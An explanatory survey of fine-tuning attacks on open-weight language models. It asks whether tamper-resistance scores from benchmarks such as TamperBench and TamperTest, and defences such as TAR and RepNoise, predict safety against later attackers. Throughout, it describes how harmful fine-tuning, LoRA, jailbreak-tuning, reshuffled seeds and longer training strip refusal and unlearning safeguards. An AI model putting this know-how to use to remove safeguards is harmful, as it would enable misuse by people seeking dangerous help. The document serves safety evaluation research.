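# Does robustness to fine-tuning attacks predict a model's safety against future threats?

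## Fine-tuning attacks and what it means to predict safety

A fine-tuning attack trains a released language model further in a way that weakens its safeguards. To prevent harmful use, developers train models to have safeguards, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests or a lack of dangerous knowledge. Researchers test these safeguards by running fine-tuning attacks under controlled conditions and checking how much harmful help the altered model gives. The tests measure tamper resistance, which is how well safeguards survive such changes while the model stays useful.

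People who decide whether to release a model want to use the result to predict how well the model will resist attackers who come after the test. Those attackers may have more time than the testers had, and some will use methods that nobody had invented when the test took place. The score alone doesn't establish how well the model will resist them.

### Weights, fine-tuning and release

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. Even small models have hundreds of millions of them. During training, the developer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. If θ stands for the weights and L(θ) for the size of the error, each step replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where the gradient ∇L(θ) points in the direction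 in which the error grows fastest and η controls the step size.

Fine-tuning applies the same rule to a finished model, using a smaller and more specialized set of examples. A law firm might fine-tune a model on contracts, or a hospital on medical notes. The rule works the same way regardless of why someone fine-tunes the model. If the examples show a model complying with harmful requests, the updates make compliance more likely, just as the developer's examples of refusal made refusal more likely. Fine-tuning also costs very little compared with the original training, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for leading models.

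Whether an outsider can do this depends on access. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a scale of access that starts with models nobody outside the company can use, then moves through chat applications and programming interfaces to interfaces that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. The scale ends with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. Most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because the developer keeps the training data and code private.

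Releasing a model's weights lets researchers examine the model directly, groups with little money build on work they could never have paid for, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But a release is permanent. Although a hosting website can stop casual users by taking the files down, anyone who already has a copy can keep it or post it elsewhere. A company that serves a closed model from its own computers can correct a flaw for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, which an attacker has no reason to do. Any forecast about an open-weight model's safeguards therefore has to hold for as long as somebody keeps the files.

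### Three families of safeguard

Releasing a model's weights also narrows the choice of defences. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) sorts safeguards by how much control the developer needs over where the model runs. Filters on questions and answers, and rules about who may have an account, only work on a server that the developer controls, so they cannot protect a model that runs on an attacker's own computer. The remaining defences must be built into the weights, and they fall into three families.

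Refusal training is the most common safeguard. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or has people rate the model's answers and rewards the ones they prefer. This changes how the model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove any of it, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals.

Unlearning aims to remove a model's knowledge of a chosen subject, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. After the main training, the developer trains the model further to do worse on that subject while keeping its performance on everything else as steady as possible. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) judge that unlearning can make models safer but prevent some legitimate uses of the same knowledge, and that making it robust has remained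 difficult. The difficulty is that this training may suppress knowledge without erasing it, and suppressed knowledge can return with a little more training.

In the third family, data filtering, the developer removes documents on the dangerous subject from the training text before training, so that the model never learns the material. An attacker then has to have the material and teach it to the model. Filtering is expensive to test, since each experiment requires training a model from scratch, and filters both miss dangerous documents and discard harmless ones. The Singapore Consensus nonetheless ranks it among the best available protections against later modification, citing an experiment in which it resisted modification more than ten times better than defences added after training.

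A single developer can combine all three, but they fail in different ways, and a test built for one can be uninformative about another. For example, counting refusals gives little information about a filtered model that answers every question but gets the dangerous ones wrong.

### The discovery of 2023

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusal training. They fine-tuned Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its servers. Ten harmful examples were enough to compromise the refusals, at a cost of less than 20 cents on OpenAI's service (*The Open-Weight Paradox*, 2026). Fine-tuning on entirely harmless data also weakened safety, so a company that adapts a model for customer service may accidentally remove some of its refusals and then offer the weakened model to the public.

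Other groups soon reported similar results. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists several of these groups, including one that undid the safety training of the largest Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing and another that removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service.

The models in these studies are long obsolete, but the finding still holds for newer ones. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, concluded in 2025 that safeguards could still be removed in minutes with a few dozen examples. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models in *TAMPERBENCH* and found at least one highly effective attack on each. They too list harmless fine-tuning among the things that destabilise refusals. Outside the laboratory, analyses cited in *International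 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found numerous open-weight models that people had already fine-tuned for harmful tasks or to switch off safeguards.

### Correlation, reliability and predictive validity

Other fields have long used tests to stand in for later, more important outcomes, and they have terms for this. For example, a university might give applicants an entrance exam and record their grades a year later.

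Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together. To compute it, the university calculates how many standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) each student's exam score is above or below the average, and does the same for grades. It then multiplies the two figures for each student and takes the mean of the results. The correlation lies between −1 and 1. A correlation of 1 means that exam scores plotted against grades fall exactly on a rising line, and 0 means that no straight line predicts grades from exam scores better than guessing the average grade for everyone.

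Reliability is how closely a test's results agree when someone repeats it. If the same applicants take an equivalent entrance exam a week later and rank in a very different order, the exam is measuring luck as much as ability. Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts a later outcome. For an entrance exam, the usual measure is the correlation between exam scores and later grades.

The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how a test's reliability limits its ability to predict. So long as the random errors in exam scores and grades are unrelated, the correlation between the two cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. An exam with a reliability of 0.64 and grades with a reliability of 0.81 can correlate at 0.72 at most (0.8 times 0.9), even if ability fully determines both. An unreliable test therefore predicts poorly, whatever it measures. A reliable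 test can also predict poorly. For example, a tape measure gives highly repeatable figures for students' height, but these will not help much in predicting their grades.

For safeguards, the models correspond to the students and a fine-tuning test corresponds to the exam. The grades correspond to how much harmful help each model gives after some later attack. Three complications from the exam example also apply.

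Samples are small. Hossain and colleagues had 21 models, several of them closely related, whereas an admissions office has thousands of students. Even if all 21 models were independent, an observed correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to nearly 0.8.

A test's scores must also vary enough to predict anything. If every applicant fails an exam by a similar margin, the small differences between their scores are mostly noise and have no predictive value. A test that nearly all models fail has the same problem.

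Students who drill on old exam papers raise their scores more than their ability. Similarly, a developer can inflate a defence's score, without any bad intent, by tuning the defence against the same attacks that will later be used to score it. Researchers can address this with a held-out attack, which they use neither to build the defence nor to calculate the score they use for prediction.

### Which model is safer, and how safe is it?

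A high correlation can still mislead anyone who needs to know an absolute amount. Suppose a test measures how much harmful help a model gives, on a scale from 0 to 1. After a short attack, model A scores 0.2 and model B scores 0.4. After a longer attack, A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.9. The early scores correctly predicted which model would be more harmful and by how much, but anyone who took 0.2 as a forecast of A's later score would have been 0.5 too low. Correlation can't reveal this kind of error, because adding the same amount to every outcome leaves the correlation unchanged.

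A researcher choosing between two defences only needs to predict which will be safer, but a company deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to predict how safe the model will be, because even the safest of several models may be too unsafe to release. Testing a prediction of how safe a model will be requires comparing predicted with actual values, and ideally measuring how often the actual value was worse than predicted and by how much. When a release can't be reversed, overestimating safety does more harm than underestimating it.

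### How far a threat can lie from the test

A forecast may be correct for some future threats but not others. The threats can be roughly ordered by how many of the test's conditions still apply.

The case closest to the test is a repeat of the same attack with the same attack budget, meaning the same limits on training steps, data, compute and attempts. The runs differ only by chance, such as in the order of the training examples, so predicting the outcome just requires the test to be reliable.

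The next case is the same attack run for longer than the testers ran it. A model's harmfulness may stay flat throughout the tested range and rise steeply just beyond it, and no measurement inside the range could distinguish that model from one whose harmfulness stays flat however long the attack runs.

Fine-tuning is only one form of tampering. An attacker with the weights can also alter the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while answering, without any training. Prompt attacks don't modify the model and work through the wording of the request. A model's robustness to fine-tuning can predict its resistance to these other attacks only if some shared property protects it against both them and fine-tuning.

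An adaptive attacker is harder to forecast because they study how a particular safeguard works and design the attack around it. Statistical forecasting assumes that future cases resemble past ones, but an adaptive attacker deliberately tries to make them different.

The most distant changes are in the circumstances themselves. A developer or government may redraw the line between acceptable and harmful answers, so that refusals once counted as correct no longer are, or the reverse. Access may also change. Thieves could copy a closed model's weights and then treat it as an open one, although Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Safety Report that they knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. Models' abilities change too. The same failure to refuse does little damage in a model that knows almost nothing about pathogens, but may do a great deal in one that can guide laboratory work.

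This order reflects how far each departure is from the test, not how dangerous it is. A new kind of attack may be weaker than the one tested, and real attackers can combine several departures at once.

### Why the forecast matters now

The safeguards inside open-weight models matter more as those models become more capable, and they follow closely behind closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears.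 Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses its own index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The size of the lag is more certain than whether it is shrinking, because by Raschka's method Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind the following January.

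An ability that first appears in a closed model, behind the company's filters and account checks, can be available in a downloadable model just three to six months later, protected only by that model's trained-in safeguards. The Singapore Consensus reports that AI systems already outperform PhD-level experts on some benchmarks of biological and chemical knowledge relevant to misuse.

In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed what Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published about their open-weight models and found no sign that any of the three had evaluated its models after trying to remove their safeguards. OpenAI did so for the open-weight models it released that August, and reported that the maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below its threshold for high capability. A year later, Bengio and colleagues wrote in the Singapore Consensus that such testing was still uncommon and that it was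 unclear how to rigorously estimate a model's worst behaviour under realistic tampering.

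## How a robustness score is made and whether it repeats

A robustness score summarizes the results of many attacks on a model in one or two numbers. The testers decide which attacks to include, how hard to search for the most damaging version of each, how to rate the attacked model's answers, and how much loss of general ability to tolerate. Two careful teams can make different choices and give the same model different scores. A team that repeats its own test may also get a different score, because fine-tuning involves chance.

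### TamperBench's search for the worst case

Hossain and colleagues' framework, TamperBench, makes most of these decisions explicit. Its 21 models have between 0.6 billion and 8 billion weights and belong to three families: Llama from Meta, Qwen from Alibaba, and the models of the French company Mistral. Sixteen are ordinary releases. Eight of these are base models, trained only to continue text, and the other eight were trained further to answer questions and refuse some of them. The remaining five are versions of a single Llama model to which various research groups had added defences.

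The nine attacks cover accidental as well as malicious damage to a model's safeguards. Two fine-tune the model on harmless text, as a company adapting it might. Six fine-tune it on harmful examples. One of these adjusts all the weights, and another uses LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. A third uses another language, and the other three use jailbreak-tuning, which trains the model to comply when a request has a particular framing. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged and alters the model's internal representation of the prompt.

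For each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, a search program runs 40 trials on every model. In each trial, it picks a combination of training settings, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model, and measures the copy's harmfulness and general ability. The harm measure is a StrongREJECT score, for which a language model grades the answers to a set of harmful requests on whether the attacked model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing its answer was. The program measures general ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects. It uses the results of earlier trials to choose settings for later ones, to push the harm score as high as possible. For 21 models, this comes to 6,720 fine-tuning runs.

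Hossain and colleagues did not run such a search for the attack on internal representations, because each run takes seven to eight times the computing resources of a fine-tuning run. They used one configuration from earlier research instead. The attack had comparatively mild effects on the models with 7 or 8 billion weights, but that may be partly because they didn't search for stronger configurations.

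After the 40 trials, the framework discards any in which accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by more than 10% of its starting value. A model that began at 45%, for example, must still score at least 40.5%. The highest harm score among the remaining trials becomes the result for that model and attack. Without this rule, the search can select attacks that make a model comply with every request but badly damage its ability to help. In one search without the rule, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 59% on MMLU-Pro to 18%.

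A trial close to the 10% limit can pass or fail by luck. With 560 questions, the measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is 45% has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, nearly half the permitted drop of 4.5 points. Asking the same questions before and after the attack cancels only part of this error.

Each model gets two summary scores. The worst-case score is the highest harm score from any of the nine attacks, so it represents an attacker who tries them all and keeps the most effective one. The malicious average is the mean harm score across the seven attacks that don't use harmless data. It roughly indicates how much searching an attacker would need, because a model with a high worst-case score and a low average is vulnerable to only a few of the attacks.

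All 21 models had worst-case scores above 0.74. Among the six undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights, worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 and malicious averages from 0.82 to 0.85. One form of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models, but its mean of 0.84 was only slightly above the means for harmful fine-tuning of all the weights (0.82) and the LoRA version (0.81). The team also used harmful LoRA fine-tuning on two larger models, reaching 0.86 on one with 32 billion weights and 0.93 on one with 70 billion, so the weakness isn't limited to small models.

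Adding defences made little difference. Hossain and colleagues tested the five models that other groups had released, and also applied seven published defences to three models themselves. No defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. On two of the models, four of the seven defences left the malicious average within 0.04 of its value without a defence.

A lower harm score can also have causes unrelated to the safeguard. The smallest Qwen base model had a malicious average of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version, yet the two refused almost equally often after the attacks (12% and 10% of the time). The small model scored lower mainly because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing. Anyone who took its lower score as evidence of durable refusals would be wrong, and the error would be larger if they applied the same forecast to a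 more capable successor.

### How far measures of harm agree

Hossain and colleagues compared StrongREJECT with three other measures of harm. They recorded how much each measure changed across 48 combinations of six models and eight attacks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which shows how similarly two measures rank the combinations. StrongREJECT correlated at 0.71 with JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful behaviours, and at 0.66 with a measure of willingness to assist biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Its correlation with Policy-Eval, which rates answers against AI companies' usage policies, was 0.54.

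Hossain and colleagues cite these figures to support reporting StrongREJECT alone. The measures are clearly related, but a correlation of 0.54 means that the ranking on one accounts for only about 29% of the variance in the ranking on the other (0.54 squared). The 48 combinations also involve just six models, so they carry less information than 48 independent cases would. The correlations are also between measurements of the same attacked models at the same time. A score obtained today will probably agree less well with a harm measured in a different way after a later attack.

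Changing only the grader can also change the score. TamperBench has a second grader for StrongREJECT, a smaller model that users can run on their own machines and that was trained to imitate the main grader's scores. On the undefended Llama model, the main grader gave a malicious average of 0.85 and the smaller one gave 0.76. The gap was wider for a version of that model with a defence called CRL, so the choice of grader affects how the two models compare. The main grader again gave 0.85, which suggests that the defence achieved nothing under malicious attack, while the smaller one gave 0.70, a modest improvement on 0.76.

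The choice of benchmark can even reverse the conclusion about whether fine-tuning has made a model less safe. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares the harmfulness of a Llama model before and after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. The fine-tuned model was much less harmful than the original on the SORRY-Bench benchmark, but more harmful on part of another benchmark, BeaverTails.

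### Scoring the whole course of an attack

TamperBench scores a model once an attack has finished. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026) object in *TAMPERTEST* that such a score ignores how long the safeguard lasted. A model that stays safe for 400 training steps before collapsing would score the same as one that fails at step 50 if both end in the same state.

Their test therefore pauses a 500-step attack every 100 steps to examine the model. Safety at step t, written S(t), is the share of WMDP-Bio questions that the model gets wrong. Ability, C(t), is its average accuracy on three tests of general knowledge and reasoning. Multiplying the two gives a score for that moment, and adding up the scores over an attack of T steps gives the tamper resistance integral, or TRI:

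TRI = ∫₀ᵀ S(t) × C(t) dt

The published values lie between 0 and 1, which corresponds to dividing the integral by T, so the TRI is the average of S × C over the attack. Suppose a model's ability stays at 0.6 while its safety drops suddenly from 0.7 to 0.3. S × C is then 0.42 before the drop and 0.18 after it. The TRI is 0.37 if the drop comes at step 400 and 0.20 if it comes at step 50. A test that only examined the model at the end of the attack would give 0.18 in both cases.

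Multiplying safety by ability stops a ruined model from scoring high just because it is ignorant. Dahlgren and Muhamed also chose to multiply before averaging, because a model could otherwise score well by being safe at one time and capable at another. But models with different levels of safety and ability can still get the same score. A safety of 0.9 with an ability of 0.3 gives the same result as 0.45 with 0.6, although an attacker would find the second model much more useful.

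Across eleven models, the TRI ranged from 0.145 to 0.358, with Microsoft's small Phi-3 model scoring highest. A Llama model without any special defence scored 0.316, higher than two of the three defended models and only slightly lower than the third, which scored 0.321. So a fairly high TRI doesn't show that a model has a durable safeguard against giving biology answers, or any safeguard at all. A model that was never very good at biology gets points for its wrong answers from the start.

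To check that the results repeat, Dahlgren and Muhamed changed one training setting and attacked the ordinary Llama model again. Its TRI fell from 0.314 to 0.292. They describe the rankings as robust because this difference of 0.022 is small compared with the full range of scores. That is reasonable for telling the top of the table from the bottom, but less convincing in the middle, where only 0.018 separates second place from fifth and shifts of 0.022 could reorder all four models.

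A model with a defence called TAR got the lowest score. Its average ability was just 0.144, although its safety, averaged over the attack, was 0.917. That safety means it got only about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions right. Guessing would get 25% right, for a safety of 0.75, so the model was most likely failing to give a recognisable answer to many of the questions.

### Training a model against simulated attacks

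*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method meant mainly to keep a model from recovering knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons or cyberattacks. At the time, many researchers doubted that any safeguard could survive an attacker with full access to the weights.

The developer begins with ordinary unlearning, here by pushing the model's internal activations towards random values on text about the dangerous subject. This safeguard works well until someone attacks the model. In the team's experiments, a Llama model with only this safeguard scored 27.3% on WMDP-Bio, close to guessing, but averaged 61.6% after fine-tuning attacks.

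The second stage tries to close that gap by rehearsing the attack. The developer makes a copy of the model, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how much it has relearned. The developer then adjusts the original so that the next attack will achieve less, and repeats the cycle 750 times. In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ × E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ × L₂(θ)

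Here attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack, and E for an average over many such attacks. L₁ is small when the attacked copy still has no useful knowledge of the dangerous subject. L₂ is small when the original model still performs well on everything else. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. Tracing exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of 64 further training steps would take too much computation, so the method treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates the correction for the attacked copy and applies it to the original.

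The choice of L₁ was critical. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried to maximize the attacker's prediction error, but the model learned to raise it only for the first few steps of the attack, after which the error soon fell. Rewarding the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words worked better, keeping the error high throughout the simulated attack.

The third version of the paper claimed in its abstract that adversaries couldn't remove the safeguards even after "thousands" of fine-tuning steps, and its body reported tests against 28 attacks and resistance for up to 5,000 steps. The version published at a major machine learning conference in 2025 changed "thousands" to "hundreds". Its biology results cover 26 attacks, most of them 500 steps long. On average, these attacks raised the TAR model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio to 35.2%. The undefended model scored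 70.5%, and models with four other defences scored between 61% and 66% after attack. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, prompt attacks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

An appendix to the published version explains part of the change. The text used to preserve the model's other abilities had contained a good deal of the material the model was supposed to unlearn, which left a weakness that a prompt alone could exploit. A bug in widely used training software had also overridden the team's choice of random seeds, which set the order of the training examples, so the test attacks used only orders that had already appeared in the model's defensive training. With the bug fixed, TAR still consistently resisted attacks of 500 steps, but at 1,000 steps the outcome depended on the order.

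The set of test attacks wasn't fully independent of the defence either. Tamirisa and colleagues chose many of the attacks early on, but added others after finding that they broke intermediate versions of TAR. When one kind of attack worked, they included a short version of it in the defensive training. With this change, the model's WMDP-Bio accuracy after longer attacks of that kind fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Developers should patch the weaknesses they find, but an attack used in this way is no longer held out, and including it in the average makes the defence look stronger than it is against unseen attacks.

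### Five more runs of the same attack

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) is the most informative study so far of whether such results repeat. It tested the released TAR models and a model with another defence, RepNoise, which pushes the model's internal representations of harmful questions and answers towards random noise. RepNoise's developers had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

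Qi and colleagues first repeated the RepNoise developers' test with the same model, program, data and grading, changing only one setting to turn on random shuffling of the training examples. Without shuffling, every run of the original test gave exactly the same result, so the test could not show what would happen if an attacker used a different order. The team ran each attack five times with different seeds. The developers' reported results fell within the range of the new ones, so nobody had misreported anything. But in two of the tested configurations, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model almost as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

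TAR showed the same pattern. The original paper reported that two of three attacks failed completely, leaving accuracy on WMDP-Bio near the 25% expected from guessing, and that the third raised it to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times. The published figures fell within the range of their results, but that range was very wide. For each attack, the most successful run raised accuracy above 60%, not far below the undefended model's.

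A defence that usually works may offer little protection against an attacker who can try repeatedly. If an attack succeeds in one run out of five on average, an attacker has a 67% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts, and an 89% chance in ten. A few failed test runs also can't rule out a high success rate. If all five runs of an attack fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. TAR's published results use three runs per attack, and if all three fail, the figure is 63%. Tamirisa and colleagues averaged those three runs, which makes the published number steadier but hides the most successful run, the one an attacker would keep.

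Qi and colleagues found that other small changes also helped the attacks. Replacing the developers' training programs with a widely used one made attacks on both defences more successful and more consistent. A modest change to how the update size varied during training had a similar effect on TAR. Part of TAR's apparent strength came from attack runs that became numerically unstable and damaged the model before it could relearn anything. Attacks that remained stable recovered most of the knowledge every time. All of these were ordinary fine-tuning attacks, which TAR's developers had set out to resist.

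How the questions were asked changed the score even without an attack. The first released TAR model scored about 25% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in a chat format, let the model reply freely, and had people or another language model identify which option it chose, its accuracy rose above 45%. The model therefore still had at least some knowledge that the standard format had not detected. Fine-tuning on text unrelated to weapons also brought back much of the missing knowledge, which would be unlikely if unlearning had erased it.

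The TAR team's corrected model, which they released after cleaning the training text, no longer had this weakness. But it often produced nonsense when Qi and colleagues asked it harmless questions such as what microbiology is. Both TAR models had also lost a great deal of general ability before anyone attacked them, as the scores from Qi and colleagues show:

| Test (score in %) | No defence | First TAR model | Corrected TAR model |
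|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.7 | 55.7 | 55.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.4 | 1.5 | 4.8 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | 20.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Difficult reasoning tasks (BBH) | 56.1 | 3.4 | 24.9 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 54.7 | 4.0 | 21.1 |

TAR's developers had measured general ability mainly with MMLU, where the loss of about ten points seemed acceptable. But the model could barely do school mathematics anymore, and it had become more likely to answer other kinds of harmful requests.

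This damage helps explain why later tests of TAR gave different results. In TamperBench, a released TAR model's worst-case harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and few other defences showed any visible benefit. But TamperBench's rule about general ability compares each attacked model with its own state before the attack, so the harm score leaves out the ability TAR's model had already lost. That model started at 18% on MMLU-Pro, while the undefended one started at about 45%. TamperTest multiplies safety by ability at every step, so it ranked TAR last.

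Qi and colleagues also criticised the use of averages. Of the 28 attacks in the early version of the TAR paper, 20 were variations on a single approach using the same data. Only two used LoRA, which both teams found could defeat the defence. Suppose the two LoRA attacks bring a model to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%. The average is just under 28%, which looks like nearly complete protection, yet an attacker who uses LoRA would still succeed. Adding more variations of the failed attacks would lower the average further without making the model any safer.

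TamperBench avoids several of these problems. It searches over settings, uses standard training software and reports the worst case, so a single unlucky run has less influence. If a defence is weak and many of the 40 trials succeed, a repeated search should give a similar result. Stronger defences are harder to score reliably. If each trial independently has a one-in-20 chance of success, a search of 40 will find no successful attack about 13% of the time, so the same model could look robust in one search and broken in the next. A search that learns from earlier trials may do better, but chance would still affect scores most for the models most worth identifying.

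There is some evidence that the problem extends beyond these two defences. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) studied ordinary fine-tuning, with no attacker involved, and found a surprising degree of variation in safety test results after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up.

### What noise and narrow ranges do to a forecast

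Measuring reliability properly would take repeated scores for many models. Qi and colleagues' runs show that single results can vary enormously, but two defences are too few to give a general figure. We can still calculate the effect that a given level of reliability would have.

Suppose a robustness score has a reliability of 0.6, and a later outcome, such as the harm a model does after a new attack, has a reliability of 0.8. Under Spearman's rule, the observed correlation between them can be at most √(0.6 × 0.8), or 0.69. If the underlying correlation were 0.7, the observed one would be about 0.7 × 0.69, or 0.48.

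Averaging repeated runs makes the score more reliable. If the errors in different runs are independent, the average of k runs has a reliability of kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one run. Averaging five runs raises a reliability of 0.6 to 0.88, and the limit on the correlation from 0.69 to 0.84. But this formula applies to averages, and security testers usually need the worst result of several runs, which can still vary a lot from one set of runs to the next when attacks rarely succeed.

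Repetition does less about the other limit, which comes from the spread of the scores. Let r be the correlation in a varied group of models, and suppose a researcher studies a narrower group in which the standard deviation of the robustness scores is only a fraction u of what it was. If the relationship is a straight line and the scatter around it stays the same, the correlation in the narrower group is

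r′ = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²)

With r = 0.7 and u = 0.25, this gives 0.175/0.735, or about 0.24. The robustness score would then explain less than 6% of the variation in the later outcome, down from 49%, even though the connection between robustness and harm hadn't changed. The same thing happens when a university admits only applicants with top exam marks, then finds that those marks barely predict its students' grades.

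The six undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights in TamperBench hardly differ in robustness, with malicious averages all between 0.82 and 0.85. If a researcher attacked these six with a new method and found no correlation with their earlier scores, the result would be little evidence about whether robustness to fine-tuning matters. A fair test of the prediction needs models whose robustness varies widely, and few defences have produced such variation.

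A narrow range also lowers reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models. Suppose reliability is 0.8 in a varied group. If the real differences were a quarter as large and the noise stayed the same, the variance from those differences would fall to a sixteenth and reliability would drop to 0.2.

TamperTest's published scores allow a rough estimate of the TRI's reliability. If the difference of 0.022 between the two attacks on the Llama model is typical of the noise, reliability is about 0.95 across all eleven models and about 0.66 without the three lowest-scoring ones. Both estimates rest on a single repeated measurement of an undefended model, and the repeated attacks on TAR suggest that scores for defended models can be far noisier.

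## Whether resistance lasts when the same attack continues

Even a perfectly repeatable score would describe only attacks of the length the testers chose. The developer of an open-weight model commits to a defence before release, and the attacker decides afterwards how long to train. Longer training is the easiest way to strengthen an attack, since it takes no new ideas and very little money. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that an attack of several thousand steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

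Researchers who fool classifiers with slightly altered inputs faced this problem earlier. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues advised anyone testing a defence to plot the attack's success against the number of iterations, and to check that doubling the iterations doesn't make the attack more successful. They saw few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

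### What the defences assume about the attacker

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) surveys fifteen defences against malicious fine-tuning, twelve of them published since 2025. Most try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Three instead try to make that learning ruin the model's general ability, so that the attacker ends up with a model too weak to be useful. The fifteen defences reduce to four training objectives, each based on narrow assumptions about the attacker.

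The most common objective asks for weights that stay safe when someone changes them a little. The developer trains the model to minimise

max_{δ∈Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λ L_c(θ)

δ is a change to the weights, θ (some defences change the activations instead). Δ is the set of changes that the developer considers, typically all those up to a certain size. L_align is the sum of a safety loss, L_s, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests, and a capability loss, L_c, which is low when it handles harmless ones well. The maximum selects the most damaging change in Δ. The last term is the capability loss of the unchanged model, weighted by λ. The developer is therefore looking for weights at which even the worst change in Δ does little harm.

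The objective limits the damage only from weight changes in Δ. If Δ contains every change smaller than ρ, and each step of an attack moves the weights by at most s, then an attack needs at least ρ/s steps to leave Δ. With ρ = 1 and s = 0.01, that is 100 steps. Even inside Δ, the protection is only approximate, because the developer can't search every possible change.

The second objective, which RepNoise uses, scrambles the model's internal representations of harmful material. It affects only the representations that exist when the developer applies it, and later training can build new ones. The third simulates an attack and penalises its success. TAR simulates 64 steps, while two other defences, Booster and CTRAP, simulate one. The fourth makes harmful learning reduce general ability, for instance by training the model so that updates that improve harmful answers make harmless ones worse.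 Nothing maintains this link once the attacker starts changing the weights.

Sorting the defences by objective involves some judgement. Zloczower and colleagues list the defence AntiDote under the first objective in their table but describe it under the third in their text. More importantly, a defence can work outside the conditions its developer trained for, as neural networks often do, so the survey gives a reason to expect failure but doesn't prove it.

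### The same attacks, carried further

To test the prediction, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to each of four chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights: two Llama models, one Qwen model, and Zephyr, which derives from a Mistral model. They attacked all 24 defended models at three learning rates (the η of the update rule), for a total of 72 runs. Each run lasted 3,375 steps, or three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. At 21 points in each run, they measured harm as the mean StrongREJECT score on 1,000 questions kept out of the training data, and general ability on 600 questions from four standard tests. They plotted harm and ability against the amount of training, and call these graphs "cost curves". For comparison, they attacked the undefended models in the same way.

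In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Its harmfulness score rose by 0.372 on average, and by between 0.022 and 0.520 in individual runs. In most runs, the harm appeared during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training as in the undefended model.

On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. The mean of 1,000 scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard error of up to 0.016, so these results are practically identical. The defences' ranking early in the attack therefore could not have predicted much about their final scores.

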